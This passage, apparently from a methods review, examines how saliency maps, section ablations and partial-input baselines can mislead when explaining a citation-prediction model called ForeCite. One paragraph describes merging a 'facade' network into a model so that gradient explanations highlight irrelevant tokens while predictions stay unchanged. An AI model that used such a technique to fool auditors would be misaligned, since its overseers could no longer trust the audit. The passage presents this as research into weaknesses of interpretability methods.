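The stabilization point is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, is at or below the run's median. It was epoch 3 in every run, for both models and both tasks.

That agreement is unsurprising, because any steady fall in drift over five epochs puts the stabilization point at epoch 3. Five epochs give four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. Suppose they are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06. The median is halfway between the middle two, at 0.15. The average for epochs 2 and 3 is 0.30, which is above the median, but the average for epochs 3 and 4 is exactly 0.15. The same happens with any four values that fall steadily. The result therefore shows only that heatmaps changed less and less during training.

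In a second experiment, Dhayalkar put a token that matched the label at the start of 80% of the training texts. The share of attribution on that token peaked around epoch 3, while accuracy on texts without it remained high. The best accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the runs without planted tokens, but a developer would have needed those other runs to notice the drop.

The share of attribution on the planted token revealed the shortcut, but measuring that share requires knowing which token to watch. The drift didn't reveal it, since the stabilization point was the same with and without the shortcut. Dhayalkar also didn't swap the tokens to check how strongly the predictions depended on them, so the attribution can't be compared with an independent measure of reliance.

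### Shortcuts that no single token carries

Some shortcuts, such as text length, don't correspond to any particular token. A toy model whose output is 0.01 times the number of tokens in a paper relies only on length, yet its gradient with respect to every token embedding is zero, because changing an embedding doesn't change the number of tokens. A real network has to compute length from the tokens it processes, so its gradients wouldn't all be zero, but they might be spread thinly over the whole text.

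Reliance on word overlap is hard to recognize from a heatmap. If a model decides that one sentence follows from another because they share many words, the heatmap may highlight those words, but a reader will probably conclude that the model is comparing what the sentences mean. Reliance on writing style is even harder to recognize because style depends on patterns across many words. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted tokens, and they restricted their test to shortcuts made of specific tokens.

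In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) studied length as a shortcut in programs that grade learners' spoken English. They cite an earlier attempt to trick an automatic essay marker, in which the most successful essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. It got the highest possible score from the program and the lowest from the human marker.

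Since the models don't receive length as a separate input, Gao and colleagues count length as a shortcut if a model's scores correlate with it much more strongly than human examiners' scores do. For a grader based on ModernBERT, which takes a transcript as input, scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the number of words spoken, compared with 0.66 for human scores. For one based on wav2vec 2.0, which takes the recording as input, the correlation with speaking time was 0.71, compared with 0.45 for human scores.

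A gap like this doesn't prove that a model relies too much on length. Human scores include noise that no model can predict, and this noise weakens their correlation with everything. For the best possible predictor of human scores from a text, measured by squared error, and for any feature that can be computed from that text,

correlation of predictions with the feature = correlation of human scores with the feature ÷ correlation of predictions with human scores

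The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and should be roughly right for Spearman ones. The ModernBERT grader's correlation with human scores was 0.76, so the formula gives 0.66 ÷ 0.76 = 0.87, which is what Gao and colleagues found. A grader that made the best possible use of the transcript would therefore show the same gap. Learners could still find such a grader easy to exploit by talking longer, but showing that requires padding some answers and grading them again.

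The wav2vec grader failed more clearly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the human examiners' scores, so word count alone would have been a better predictor.

Gao and colleagues reduce the dependence on length by adding a penalty during training:

loss = −(correlation with human scores) + λ × (correlation with length)

With the penalty weight λ at about 0.13, the ModernBERT grader's correlation with word count fell to the level of human graders, while its accuracy remained competitive. Its correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence, which was not penalised, hardly changed.

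A researcher could easily run the same check on ForeCite by correlating its predictions with a paper's length, number of references or number of authors. If one of these had a correlation of 0.30 with the true citation rate, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.38 with the predictions of a model as accurate as Llama-3.2-1B was with full text. Only a correlation well above that would be suspicious. A dependence on length would also complicate Hull and Bihlo's finding that the body has minimal weight, because the body could affect the prediction through its length without any of its tokens scoring high.

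### Misleading gradients in a model with normal predictions

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed that someone can change a model's gradients almost at will without affecting its predictions. They trained a second network, called a facade, to have large and misleading gradients, and merged its layers with those of the original model. Saliency maps of the merged model then highlighted irrelevant tokens, such as the common words "the" and "of". The method worked for text classification, natural language inference and question answering.

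This is possible because a function can have a steep slope while its value stays within a small range. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change the slope by as much as 1.

There is no reason to think that anyone manipulated ForeCite. The result matters more for auditors who receive a finished model from a developer who wants to hide something. It also means that two models with the same predictions can have very different heatmaps, so good predictions are not evidence that the gradients are informative.

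### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular class of attribution methods can fail even when nobody has manipulated the model. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

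The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the investigator is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Suppose an investigator wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near the current input, such as reacting to a feature or ignoring it. The investigator sees only the attribution scores. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly flagging a model that reacts, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing one that doesn't, each taken for the hardest model in the class. Under the assumptions,

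sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1, and take three models whose output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value:

| Output between 0 and 1 | Integrated gradients score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
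|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 by the halfway point, then stays level | 1 | No change |
| Rises to 2 by the halfway point, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness requires each score to equal the total change, so all three scores are 1. But a small increase in the feature would raise one model's output, lower another's, and leave the third's unchanged. With several features, linearity lets us build the same kind of example for any one of them. The proof also extends to groups of features, so adding up the scores for a whole abstract doesn't avoid the problem.

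The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and trained networks might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them text, and tested whether attribution scores could predict how the output would respond to moderate changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but every method was close to guessing on images.

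The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can perfectly distinguish models that react to a small enough change in a feature from models that don't. In a text model, such a change is a slight shift of an embedding rather than an edit to the text.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, a full ranking of them can't be both faithful to each model and the same across equally good models, because those models can differ in which feature they use more. Titles and abstracts contain overlapping information about a paper, so ForeCite's ranking of the two might change if Hull and Bihlo retrained it.

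Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. They calculate how many runs this takes when the model's slope has a known limit. Suppose the slope is never more than 1, and the question is whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by at least 0.01. If it can, five runs at random points would detect this at least 92% of the time, and they would never flag a model that ignores the feature. With ten features that can interact, the same method takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing every entry of every embedding in an abstract this way would be impractical, but a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves without the abstract can delete it and run the model once per paper.

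## What removing a section shows

In a test-time ablation, a researcher deletes the abstract from ForeCite's input and runs the same trained model again. In a retraining ablation, the researcher also deletes the abstract from the training papers and trains a new model on what is left. The same drop in correlation means something different in each experiment. Hull and Bihlo write of "training without" the title or abstract, which suggests a retraining ablation.

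### One trained model or two

A test-time ablation compares two outputs of the same model, so it gives evidence about what that model relies on. Retraining without the abstract produces a second model, which could learn to use other information in its place. Fisher and colleagues call the difference between the two models "algorithm reliance", because they share only their training procedure. It measures how much this kind of training needs the abstract, given what it can extract from everything else in the data.

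Chen and colleagues illustrate a similar choice with examples from credit scoring and biology. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model responded to, even if another model could have reached the same decision from other data. A biologist looking for genes that carry information about a disease has little interest in what one particular model relies on. With ForeCite, the test-time experiment is the one for an editor who worries that authors could raise their scores by polishing their abstracts, while someone deciding whether a citation predictor needs abstracts at all should look to the retraining experiment.

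### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two measures for test-time ablation. If m(x) is the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted label for the text x, and r is a passage in that text, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.90 for a whole paper, 0.30 without the abstract and 0.85 for the abstract alone. The abstract's comprehensiveness is 0.60, so it influenced the prediction a good deal. Its sufficiency is 0.05, which means that the abstract alone is nearly enough. (A low value on this measure means that the passage *is* sufficient, which takes some getting used to.)

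Together, the two measures can reveal redundancy, where more than one part of the input contains the same predictive information. For example, the model from the discussion of saturation outputs 1 if either the title or the abstract names a fashionable drug. When both name it, deleting either mention or keeping only one leaves the output at 1, so each mention scores 0 on both measures. An irrelevant passage would also have a comprehensiveness of 0, but its sufficiency would be 1, because the output falls to 0 when the model sees only that passage.

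To test a ranking of tokens, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the resulting changes in label probability. They report the same average for randomly ranked tokens as a baseline. A citation predictor has no label probability, but its predicted rate can be used instead. Deleting tokens can raise or lower that rate, so a researcher should average the absolute changes over papers to keep increases and decreases from cancelling out.

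### A model that relies on the abstract and can do without it

An artificial example shows how far apart the two kinds of ablation can be. Let s be the quantity to predict, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The abstract and the body each provide a noisy measurement of it, with independent errors:

abstract = s + noise with variance 1/40

body = s + noise with variance 1/30

The best linear model weights each measurement by its precision, which is 1 divided by the noise variance. The precisions are 40 and 30, and the spread of s itself contributes 1 to the total:

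prediction = 40/71 × abstract + 30/71 × body = 0.56 × abstract + 0.42 × body

This model relies on both parts, but more on the abstract. Its average squared error is 1/71, so R² is 70/71 (0.986), and the correlation r is the square root of that, 0.993.

A new model trained on the body alone would give the body a weight of 30/31, or 0.97. The model's correlation would be 0.984, only 0.009 lower than with the abstract included, because the body contains nearly everything that the abstract does.

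If a researcher instead keeps the original model and sets the abstract's value to zero, the prediction becomes 0.42 × body. Every prediction is less than half as far from the average as it should be, so R² falls to 0.66. But r is still 0.984, because correlation doesn't depend on scale and is the same for 0.42 × body as for 0.97 × body.

Exchanging abstracts between papers gives different results again:

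| What happens to the abstract | R² | r |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.993 |
| New model trained without it | 0.97 | 0.984 |
| Original model, abstract set to zero | 0.66 | 0.984 |
| Original model, abstract from a random other paper | 0.34 | 0.592 |
| Original model, abstract from another paper with the same body value | 0.95 | 0.975 |

Swapping the abstracts at random makes the average squared error 47 times as large as with the correct abstracts, so Fisher and colleagues' measure of model reliance is 47. The correlation also falls sharply, because a wrong abstract adds misleading information, whereas a zero adds none.

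Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derive general formulas for this gap in linear models. For a feature with weight w, the average squared error rises by approximately

random swaps: 2 × w² × (variance of the feature)

retraining without it: w² × (variance of the part that the other features can't predict)

The abstract's variance is 1.025, and the body accounts for all but 0.057 of it. Randomly swapping abstracts therefore raises the error by 0.65, while retraining without them raises it by 0.018. This 36-fold difference comes almost entirely from redundancy between the abstract and the body.

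Adding unpredictable noise to the example's target multiplies every correlation by the same factor. With enough noise to lower the full model's correlation to ForeCite's 0.787, the correlation without the abstract is 0.780, whether the researcher retrains the model or sets the abstract to zero. Hull and Bihlo reported 0.777 without the abstract. A drop as small as theirs is therefore compatible with a model that gives the abstract more weight than the whole body.

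So even if Hull and Bihlo ran the original model without retraining it, the small drop in r is weaker evidence against heavy reliance than it first appears. R² would be more informative, since in the matched example it falls from 0.62 to 0.41 when the abstract's value is set to zero. Hull and Bihlo published R² for their 25 main runs but only r for the ablations. ForeCite's predictions might not shrink in this way, though, because a transformer is not a weighted sum of two numbers. Each attention head's weights must add up to 1, so removing the abstract may move its share of attention to the body.

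### The experiments missing from ForeCite

Removing one section at a time can't reveal how much two sections cover for each other. For correlated features, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs jointly and retraining, which they call the most reliable check they know of. For ForeCite, four more conditions would settle most of what the published ablations leave open. These are the interpretations if Hull and Bihlo trained a new model for each:

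| Input to the new model | If r stays near 0.787 | If r falls a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the title and abstract | The rest of the paper can replace both at once | Title and abstract had covered for each other in the single removals |
| Title and abstract only | The rest adds little that this training can use | The rest contains useful information of its own |
| Body only, with no title, abstract, authors, journal or dates | The body is enough by itself | The metadata had helped to replace the missing title and abstract |
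| Body without its introduction and conclusion | Methods and results predict citations without a summary | The body had served largely as a second copy of the abstract |

The last condition matters most for Hull and Bihlo's hope that the models can use the research itself. The introduction and conclusion usually restate the abstract at greater length. In the artificial example, suppose that they supply 25 of the body's 30 units of precision and everything else supplies 5. Removing the abstract still lowers r only from 0.993 to 0.984. Removing all three lowers it to 0.913, which on ForeCite's scale would be a fall from 0.787 to 0.724.

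Real papers seem to be redundant in this way. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports on models that predict the same quantity as ForeCite, the logarithm of average monthly citations, from one part of a paper at a time. Title and abstract together scored 0.665, the introduction 0.655 and the conclusion 0.647. A model that loses the abstract can therefore use the introduction, a few hundred tokens later, as a close substitute.

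Running the same four conditions on the original model would take one forward pass per paper for each condition. If the original model did badly without the title and abstract while a retrained one did well, that would be good evidence for Hull and Bihlo's claim that these sections are convenient but not necessary.

### An early example from paper acceptance

Researchers were removing sections from papers well before ForeCite. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Academic Paper Rating Based on Modularized Hierarchical Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a network to predict whether a venue had accepted a paper on artificial intelligence. The network processed seven parts of each paper separately and combined the results using learned weights. It classified 67.7% of 1,000 test papers correctly, where guessing would get about half right. They then removed one part at a time:

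| Part removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Authors | 3.1 |
| Conclusion | 2.7 |
| Abstract | 2.2 |
| Introduction | 2.0 |
| Related work | 1.7 |
| Methods | 1.5 |
| Title | 1.1 |

Yang and colleagues inferred that a paper's authors largely determine whether it gets accepted, a much stronger claim than the experiment supports. Author names improved one network's predictions, which could happen if they merely indicated a research group or a popular topic. The differences are also small. Removing the title lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, a net loss of 11 correct predictions out of 1,000. Yang and colleagues report that every drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but they don't say what their test compared.

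They don't say whether they retrained the network after each removal. The seven drops add up to 14.3 points, most of the network's advantage over guessing. If the parts largely repeated one another, the total should be much smaller. The parts may have overlapped less than the sections of a biomedical paper do, or the network may have lost a point or two whenever any part was missing, regardless of its content. Deleting neutral text for comparison would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

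In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) treat author names as a shortcut and remove them before training. Their best models reach only 68% on submissions to one machine learning conference and 77% on a broader collection of papers. They put the ceiling at roughly 80%, because review committees often disagree about the same paper.

### Was it the missing text or the gap?

The main objection to test-time ablation is that it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. If nearly all of ForeCite's training papers had an abstract, a paper that goes straight from the title to the introduction is out of distribution. The prediction may get worse because the abstract held useful information or because the model rarely saw papers without one.

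Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy can fall because an altered input is unfamiliar. They blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in every picture in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A network trained on normal pictures classified 76.7% of normal test pictures correctly but only 0.5% of the blanked ones. A network trained on blanked pictures reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information, and the drop to 0.5% came mainly from the unfamiliar input. They recommend retraining after every removal, which they call ROAR ("remove and retrain").

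An experiment by Hooker and colleagues suggests that retraining can hide a model's reliance on the removed features. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. Removing the 12 uninformative features from the trained model quickly reduced its accuracy, but when they retrained the model without those features, its accuracy did not fall. Hooker and colleagues count the first result as a mistake. But all 16 features shared a common source of noise, and the model had probably used the uninformative ones to cancel it. If so, the original model did rely on them, and the first result correctly showed this, even though it was misleading about which features carried information about the label.

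Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, defend test-time ablation on similar grounds. They argue that when replacing part of the input changes a single trained model's prediction, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. A model that had learned to handle such gaps in training would be a different model, so its predictions are a separate question.

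They also object that a model's response to an unfamiliar gap depends partly on things nobody meant to measure, such as the random seed, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Their example is a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If a researcher replaces the word with a mask token, the classifier returns the same output whatever the word was, and nothing in its training determined what that output should be. Any importance score based on comparing that output with the original is therefore partly arbitrary.

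Swapping sections between papers avoids the gap but creates mismatched papers. Hooker and Mentch compare this to a medical dataset in which shuffling one column produces pregnant men. In their simulations, linear models handled such combinations well, but random forests and neural networks had to extrapolate, and they overrated correlated features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, make the same criticism and propose a conditional version of model reliance. One of them, Cynthia Rudin, also helped define the original version, which uses unrestricted swaps.

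For ForeCite, a conditional swap would give each paper the abstract of another paper on nearly the same subject. This keeps the input plausible but changes what the test measures. Sarpong and Commey note that replacing a feature independently of the others is equivalent to replacing it conditionally on them only when the features are independent. In the artificial example, random swaps lowered R² to 0.34 and matched swaps lowered it only to 0.95, with the same model and weights.

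### Controlling for the deletion itself

The method of removing text also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen tokens from short texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost. Blocking attention to the tokens and replacing them with the mask token reduced accuracy least. Setting their embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token, and cutting the tokens out lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention. Hull and Bihlo don't describe their method of removal. If they cut the tokens out, the introduction also moved towards the front of the input, where position alone can raise a token's influence.

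As a control, the researcher can make a sham removal, deleting neutral text from a second version of the paper and subtracting its effect from that of the real removal. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) reports this test on two publicly released acceptance predictors and 93 papers. Deleting evidence lowered the scores by only 0.031 and 0.028 standard deviations more than deleting neutral text, and both confidence intervals included zero. Yet deleting evidence moved the first predictor's score by an average of 0.125 standard deviations, up or down. Someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that the predictor was responding to the evidence.

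Numerical precision also affected the result. Recomputing the scores with 32-bit numbers reduced the first predictor's contrast from 0.031 to 0.014. Anyone looking for small effects in ForeCite should check whether precision changes them, because Hull and Bihlo stored the language model's weights in four bits.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal is an unreliable test for large language models because they may ignore the input and answer from what they learned in training. If a model ignores the abstract, the test correctly shows that deleting it has little effect. Memorisation is a more serious problem, because a model could use a famous paper's title to recover what the missing abstract said. The test would then underestimate how much the model depends on that information, though only for papers the model has memorised.

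### Training a model on incomplete papers

Another reply to the out-of-distribution objection is to train the model on texts with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points and improved accuracy on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing tokens.

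Training on text with gaps also changed the explanation scores. In one test, the researchers searched random selections of tokens for those whose removal most reduced BERT's confidence in its answers to yes/no questions. The best selections had a comprehensiveness of 56 points for an ordinary model and 32 for one trained on gaps. Some of the tokens' apparent importance probably came from how unusual the incomplete text was, although the two figures describe different models.

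Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar method. They leave half of each training batch complete and remove a random share of the tokens, from none to all, from the other half. They then test statistically whether the model's internal values for incomplete texts resemble those it produced for similar texts in validation. To deal with redundancy, they recompute the importance scores after each round of removals, since a token may become important only after its duplicate is removed.

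They prefer this to retraining because retraining takes a lot of compute, measures a different model, and can leak the correct label. If a researcher uses importance scores to choose which tokens to remove from each training text, the pattern of gaps can reveal the label. Removing the abstract from every paper avoids that problem because the gap is always the same.

A definition from 2026 makes this kind of training a requirement. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions for a stated set of changes to the input:

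- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each change to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included such changes or explicitly prepared the model for them.

They argue that gradients on ordinary models fail the first condition, since the effect of a tiny shift needn't predict the effect of a deletion. Ordinary deletion fails the second. By this standard, Hull and Bihlo's gradients don't establish how ForeCite uses abstracts. Deleting abstracts from the finished model's input wouldn't either, unless its training included many papers without them. The validity condition is stricter than some purposes require. If a journal plans to run ForeCite on submissions that lack abstracts, it needs to know how the model responds to their absence, even if the model wasn't trained on such papers.

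Dropping whole sections at random during training, as Hull and Bihlo propose, would satisfy the validity condition for section removal, but a researcher would have to choose the dropout rate with the later tests in mind. If training drops the title, abstract, introduction and remaining body independently, each 30% of the time, only about 2% of papers will be reduced to the abstract alone, or about 2,500 examples per pass through a training set of 130,000 papers.

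Such training wouldn't necessarily reduce the reliance that Hull and Bihlo want to correct. In the artificial example, suppose half of the training papers have their abstracts set to zero. A linear model that can't tell a missing abstract from an average one does best with weights of 0.06 for the abstract and 0.94 for the body, so it almost stops using abstracts. A more flexible model can detect when the abstract is missing. It does best by giving the body a weight of 0.97 in those cases and otherwise going back to 0.56 for the abstract and 0.42 for the body. A language model could easily notice that a paper has no abstract, so ForeCite might learn to cope without abstracts but still rely on them when they are present.

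This also affects what a later test-time ablation can show. Deleting the abstract lowers the flexible model's R² from 0.99 to 0.97, the same drop as retraining without it. The ablation tests a single model, whose training included texts with no abstract, but it still measures how replaceable the abstract is. To measure how much the model relies on an abstract that is present, a researcher has to change the abstract rather than delete it.

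### Combining saliency with removal

Saliency and removal can disagree even when neither is wrong. Hooker and Mentch describe a model whose output jumps at a threshold far from any real input. Gradients at real inputs are small, yet moving an input across the threshold changes the prediction a great deal. Hase and colleagues found that plain gradients were much worse than other methods at finding the tokens whose removal matters. However, they summed each token's signed gradient components, the rule that also did badly on planted shortcuts in BERT, so a gradient norm might have done better.

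The ForeCite result belongs in the second row of the table below, probably in the last column, since Hull and Bihlo describe training without the sections. A drop is "large" only in comparison with a sham removal or, if the model was retrained, with the variation between training runs.

| Saliency of the section | Drop | Removed from the trained model | Removed before training a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
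| High | Large | The model relies on the section. Whether that is a shortcut depends on the task. | The section has information that the new model couldn't find elsewhere. The original model probably used it. |
| High | Small | The saliency may come from position, or other sections may cover for this one. If the only measure was r, check R² and the change in each prediction. | The section is replaceable. The original model may have relied on it heavily or hardly at all. |
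| Low | Large | The gradients may have missed a saturated feature or many weak influences. The model may also be reacting to the gap. | The section is probably necessary, and the gradients understated it. Retrain with other seeds to rule out a bad run. |
| Low | Small | The model probably makes little use of the section, unless another one duplicates it. Remove both to check. | The data don't make the section necessary. The drop says little about the original model. |

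## How much titles and abstracts predict on their own

A researcher can also remove everything except the abstract. A model trained and tested on only part of each input is called a partial-input baseline, and its score shows how well that part alone predicts the label. Hull and Bihlo didn't train one on titles and abstracts. Other researchers have, for citations and peer review. Research on natural language inference, where these baselines have had the most scrutiny, shows why it is easy to read too much into their scores.

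### Hypothesis-only models

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). A standard dataset, SNLI, has 570,000 such pairs. Its premises come from photo captions, for which paid workers wrote a hypothesis for each label.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) argues that this procedure left patterns in the workers' wording. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the neutral hypothesis adds that she does it to provide for her family. A photo can't show a motive, so adding one is an easy way to write a sentence that may or may not be true. A model could learn to associate motives with the neutral label and ignore the premise. A simple classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs in the hypotheses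 did far better than guessing. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended that every new dataset come with a hypothesis-only baseline.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure for a partial-input baseline, which is a retraining ablation that removes nearly all of the input. Researchers choose one part of the input, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the cut examples.

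*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that predicting the label from the hypothesis alone is an ill-defined task, because the label describes a relation between two sentences. Doing much better than chance is therefore a sign of a flaw in the data. This doesn't apply to citation prediction, because predicting citations from an abstract is a reasonable task.

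### What a weak baseline can miss

Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show that data can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline does badly. In the first, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a full-input model can get the answer from the premise.

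A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so the second dataset splits the label between two code words, one in each sentence. For example, when the premise contains code word A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. Neither sentence alone reveals the label, but a model that sees both can label every example correctly without understanding either.

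They found a milder version of this in the real data. Their BERT classifier was right on 88.3% of examples when given both sentences and 70.1% when given only the hypothesis. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only accuracy to 74.6%, which means the model solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because people in the training captions smile at cameras.

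A citation predictor could use the same kind of shortcut. Suppose papers on drug A attract many citations only before 2012 and papers on drug B only after, and each drug accounts for half of the papers in both periods. Neither topic nor date alone would then predict citations, but a model given both would predict perfectly without using anything about the research except its topic. ForeCite's input includes publication dates where they were available, so a poor score for an abstract-only model wouldn't rule out this shortcut.

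### Models that could ignore the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, examined the opposite inference. They trained one RoBERTa model on hypotheses alone and another on premises and hypotheses together. The hypothesis-only model got 70% of SNLI test examples right and the full-input model got 91%, so the full-input model could have reached most of its correct answers from the wording of the hypothesis.

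To find out, they picked examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model already got right. They then rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this because she is walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

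A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and get nearly all of the edited examples wrong. The full-input model got 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, and about 75% of 300 more from a related task, so it clearly used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but that holds for only five of the six kinds of SNLI edit; accuracy was 42% when the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment. The fall from 91% to 73% suggests that the wording of the hypothesis still had some influence, although the edited premises may also have been harder.

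*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that the difference in accuracy between a baseline and a full model equals gains minus losses. A 21-point lead could mean that the full input corrected 21 answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or corrected 30 and spoiled nine. The lead is therefore only a minimum for how often the rest of the input made a difference.

When the abstract and body carry much of the same information, a model given both can rely heavily on the body and still barely outperform a model given only the abstract. In the artificial example from the previous section, the abstract-only model would have a correlation of 0.988, compared with 0.993 for the full model, even though the full model also relies heavily on the body.

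### Predicting impact from titles and abstracts

Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *From Words to Worth*, fine-tuned language models on the titles and abstracts of more than 12,000 papers, mostly on AI, from 2020 to 2022. They didn't predict raw citation counts, which depend heavily on a paper's field and age. For each paper, they had ChatGPT name the topic, retrieved 1,000 papers on that topic from within six months of its publication, and computed

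impact score = 1 − e^(−citations ÷ average citations of the 1,000 papers)

If the comparison papers average 20 citations, a paper with 20 citations scores 0.63 and one with 60 scores 0.95.

Their best model, based on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, had an average error of 0.216. This is only a modest improvement on answering 0.5 every time, which gives an average error of 0.25. The baseline is that low because they chose the papers so that the impact scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

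The model did much better on the other measure, NDCG@20, which compares the model's top 20 papers with the best possible 20. It scored 0.901, where 1 is perfect and a random order would get about 0.44. An older kind of network scored 0.646 with the same text. So titles and abstracts seem to contain enough information to pick out some high-impact papers, even though the predictions for most papers are rough.

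A score based on 20 papers is also unstable. It varied from 0.849 to 0.901 with the wording of the prompt, and from 0.740 to 0.901 across five language models with nearly equal average errors. The headline figure, 0.901, is the highest of these scores.

The fine-tuning seems to matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by de Winter, who asked ChatGPT to rate more than 2,000 abstracts without training it on citations. Its ratings correlated only 0.18 with citation counts, but above 0.4 with the number of people who saved a paper in the reference manager Mendeley.

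Zhao and colleagues report no full-text version of their model, so their results don't show how much the rest of a paper would add.

### Comparing the sections of a paper

*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* does compare the parts of a paper, using articles on computational linguistics. An existing language model, SPECTER2, turned each part into a single vector, and a small network learned to predict the logarithm of monthly citations from that vector. These are the Spearman correlations with the true values, averaged over five training runs:

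| Part of the paper | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.498 |
| Introduction | 0.452 |
| Experiments and results | 0.449 |
| Conclusion | 0.431 |
| Methods | 0.399 |
| Related work | 0.393 |
| Research hypothesis, as summarised by GPT-3.5 | 0.366 |

The title and abstract gave better predictions than any section of the body, and adding all the other sections improved the predictions only marginally. The researchers suggest that the title and abstract capture most of what a paper's content can predict, and that outside factors such as the authors' networks account for much of the rest. They also note that their dataset was small and that larger models overfitted on it.

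The design may also have put the body at a disadvantage. When a section was too long for SPECTER2, the researchers split it into pieces and averaged the vectors. An abstract usually fits in one piece, but a remarkable result in one paragraph of a long experiments section would largely disappear in the average. A model like ForeCite, which processes the whole text in order, might get more from the body.

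The same approach worked less well for review scores. On submissions to many conferences, a model given titles and abstracts picked the more cited of two papers 60.8% of the time, but the better reviewed one only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. Differences in reviewing standards between conferences explain part of this failure. Within ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the model was right 64.8% of the time for citations and 59.4% for review scores.

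The researchers then used approximate Shapley values, the scores SHAP is based on, to see which phrases most affected the predictions of the models trained on ICLR papers. When the input was the title and abstract, phrases that claim strong results, such as "a speedup compared to state-of-the-art systems", consistently raised the prediction. When the input was only the research hypothesis, the names of methods and topics had more effect. Some phrases, including "efficient exploration", moved citation and review predictions in opposite directions.

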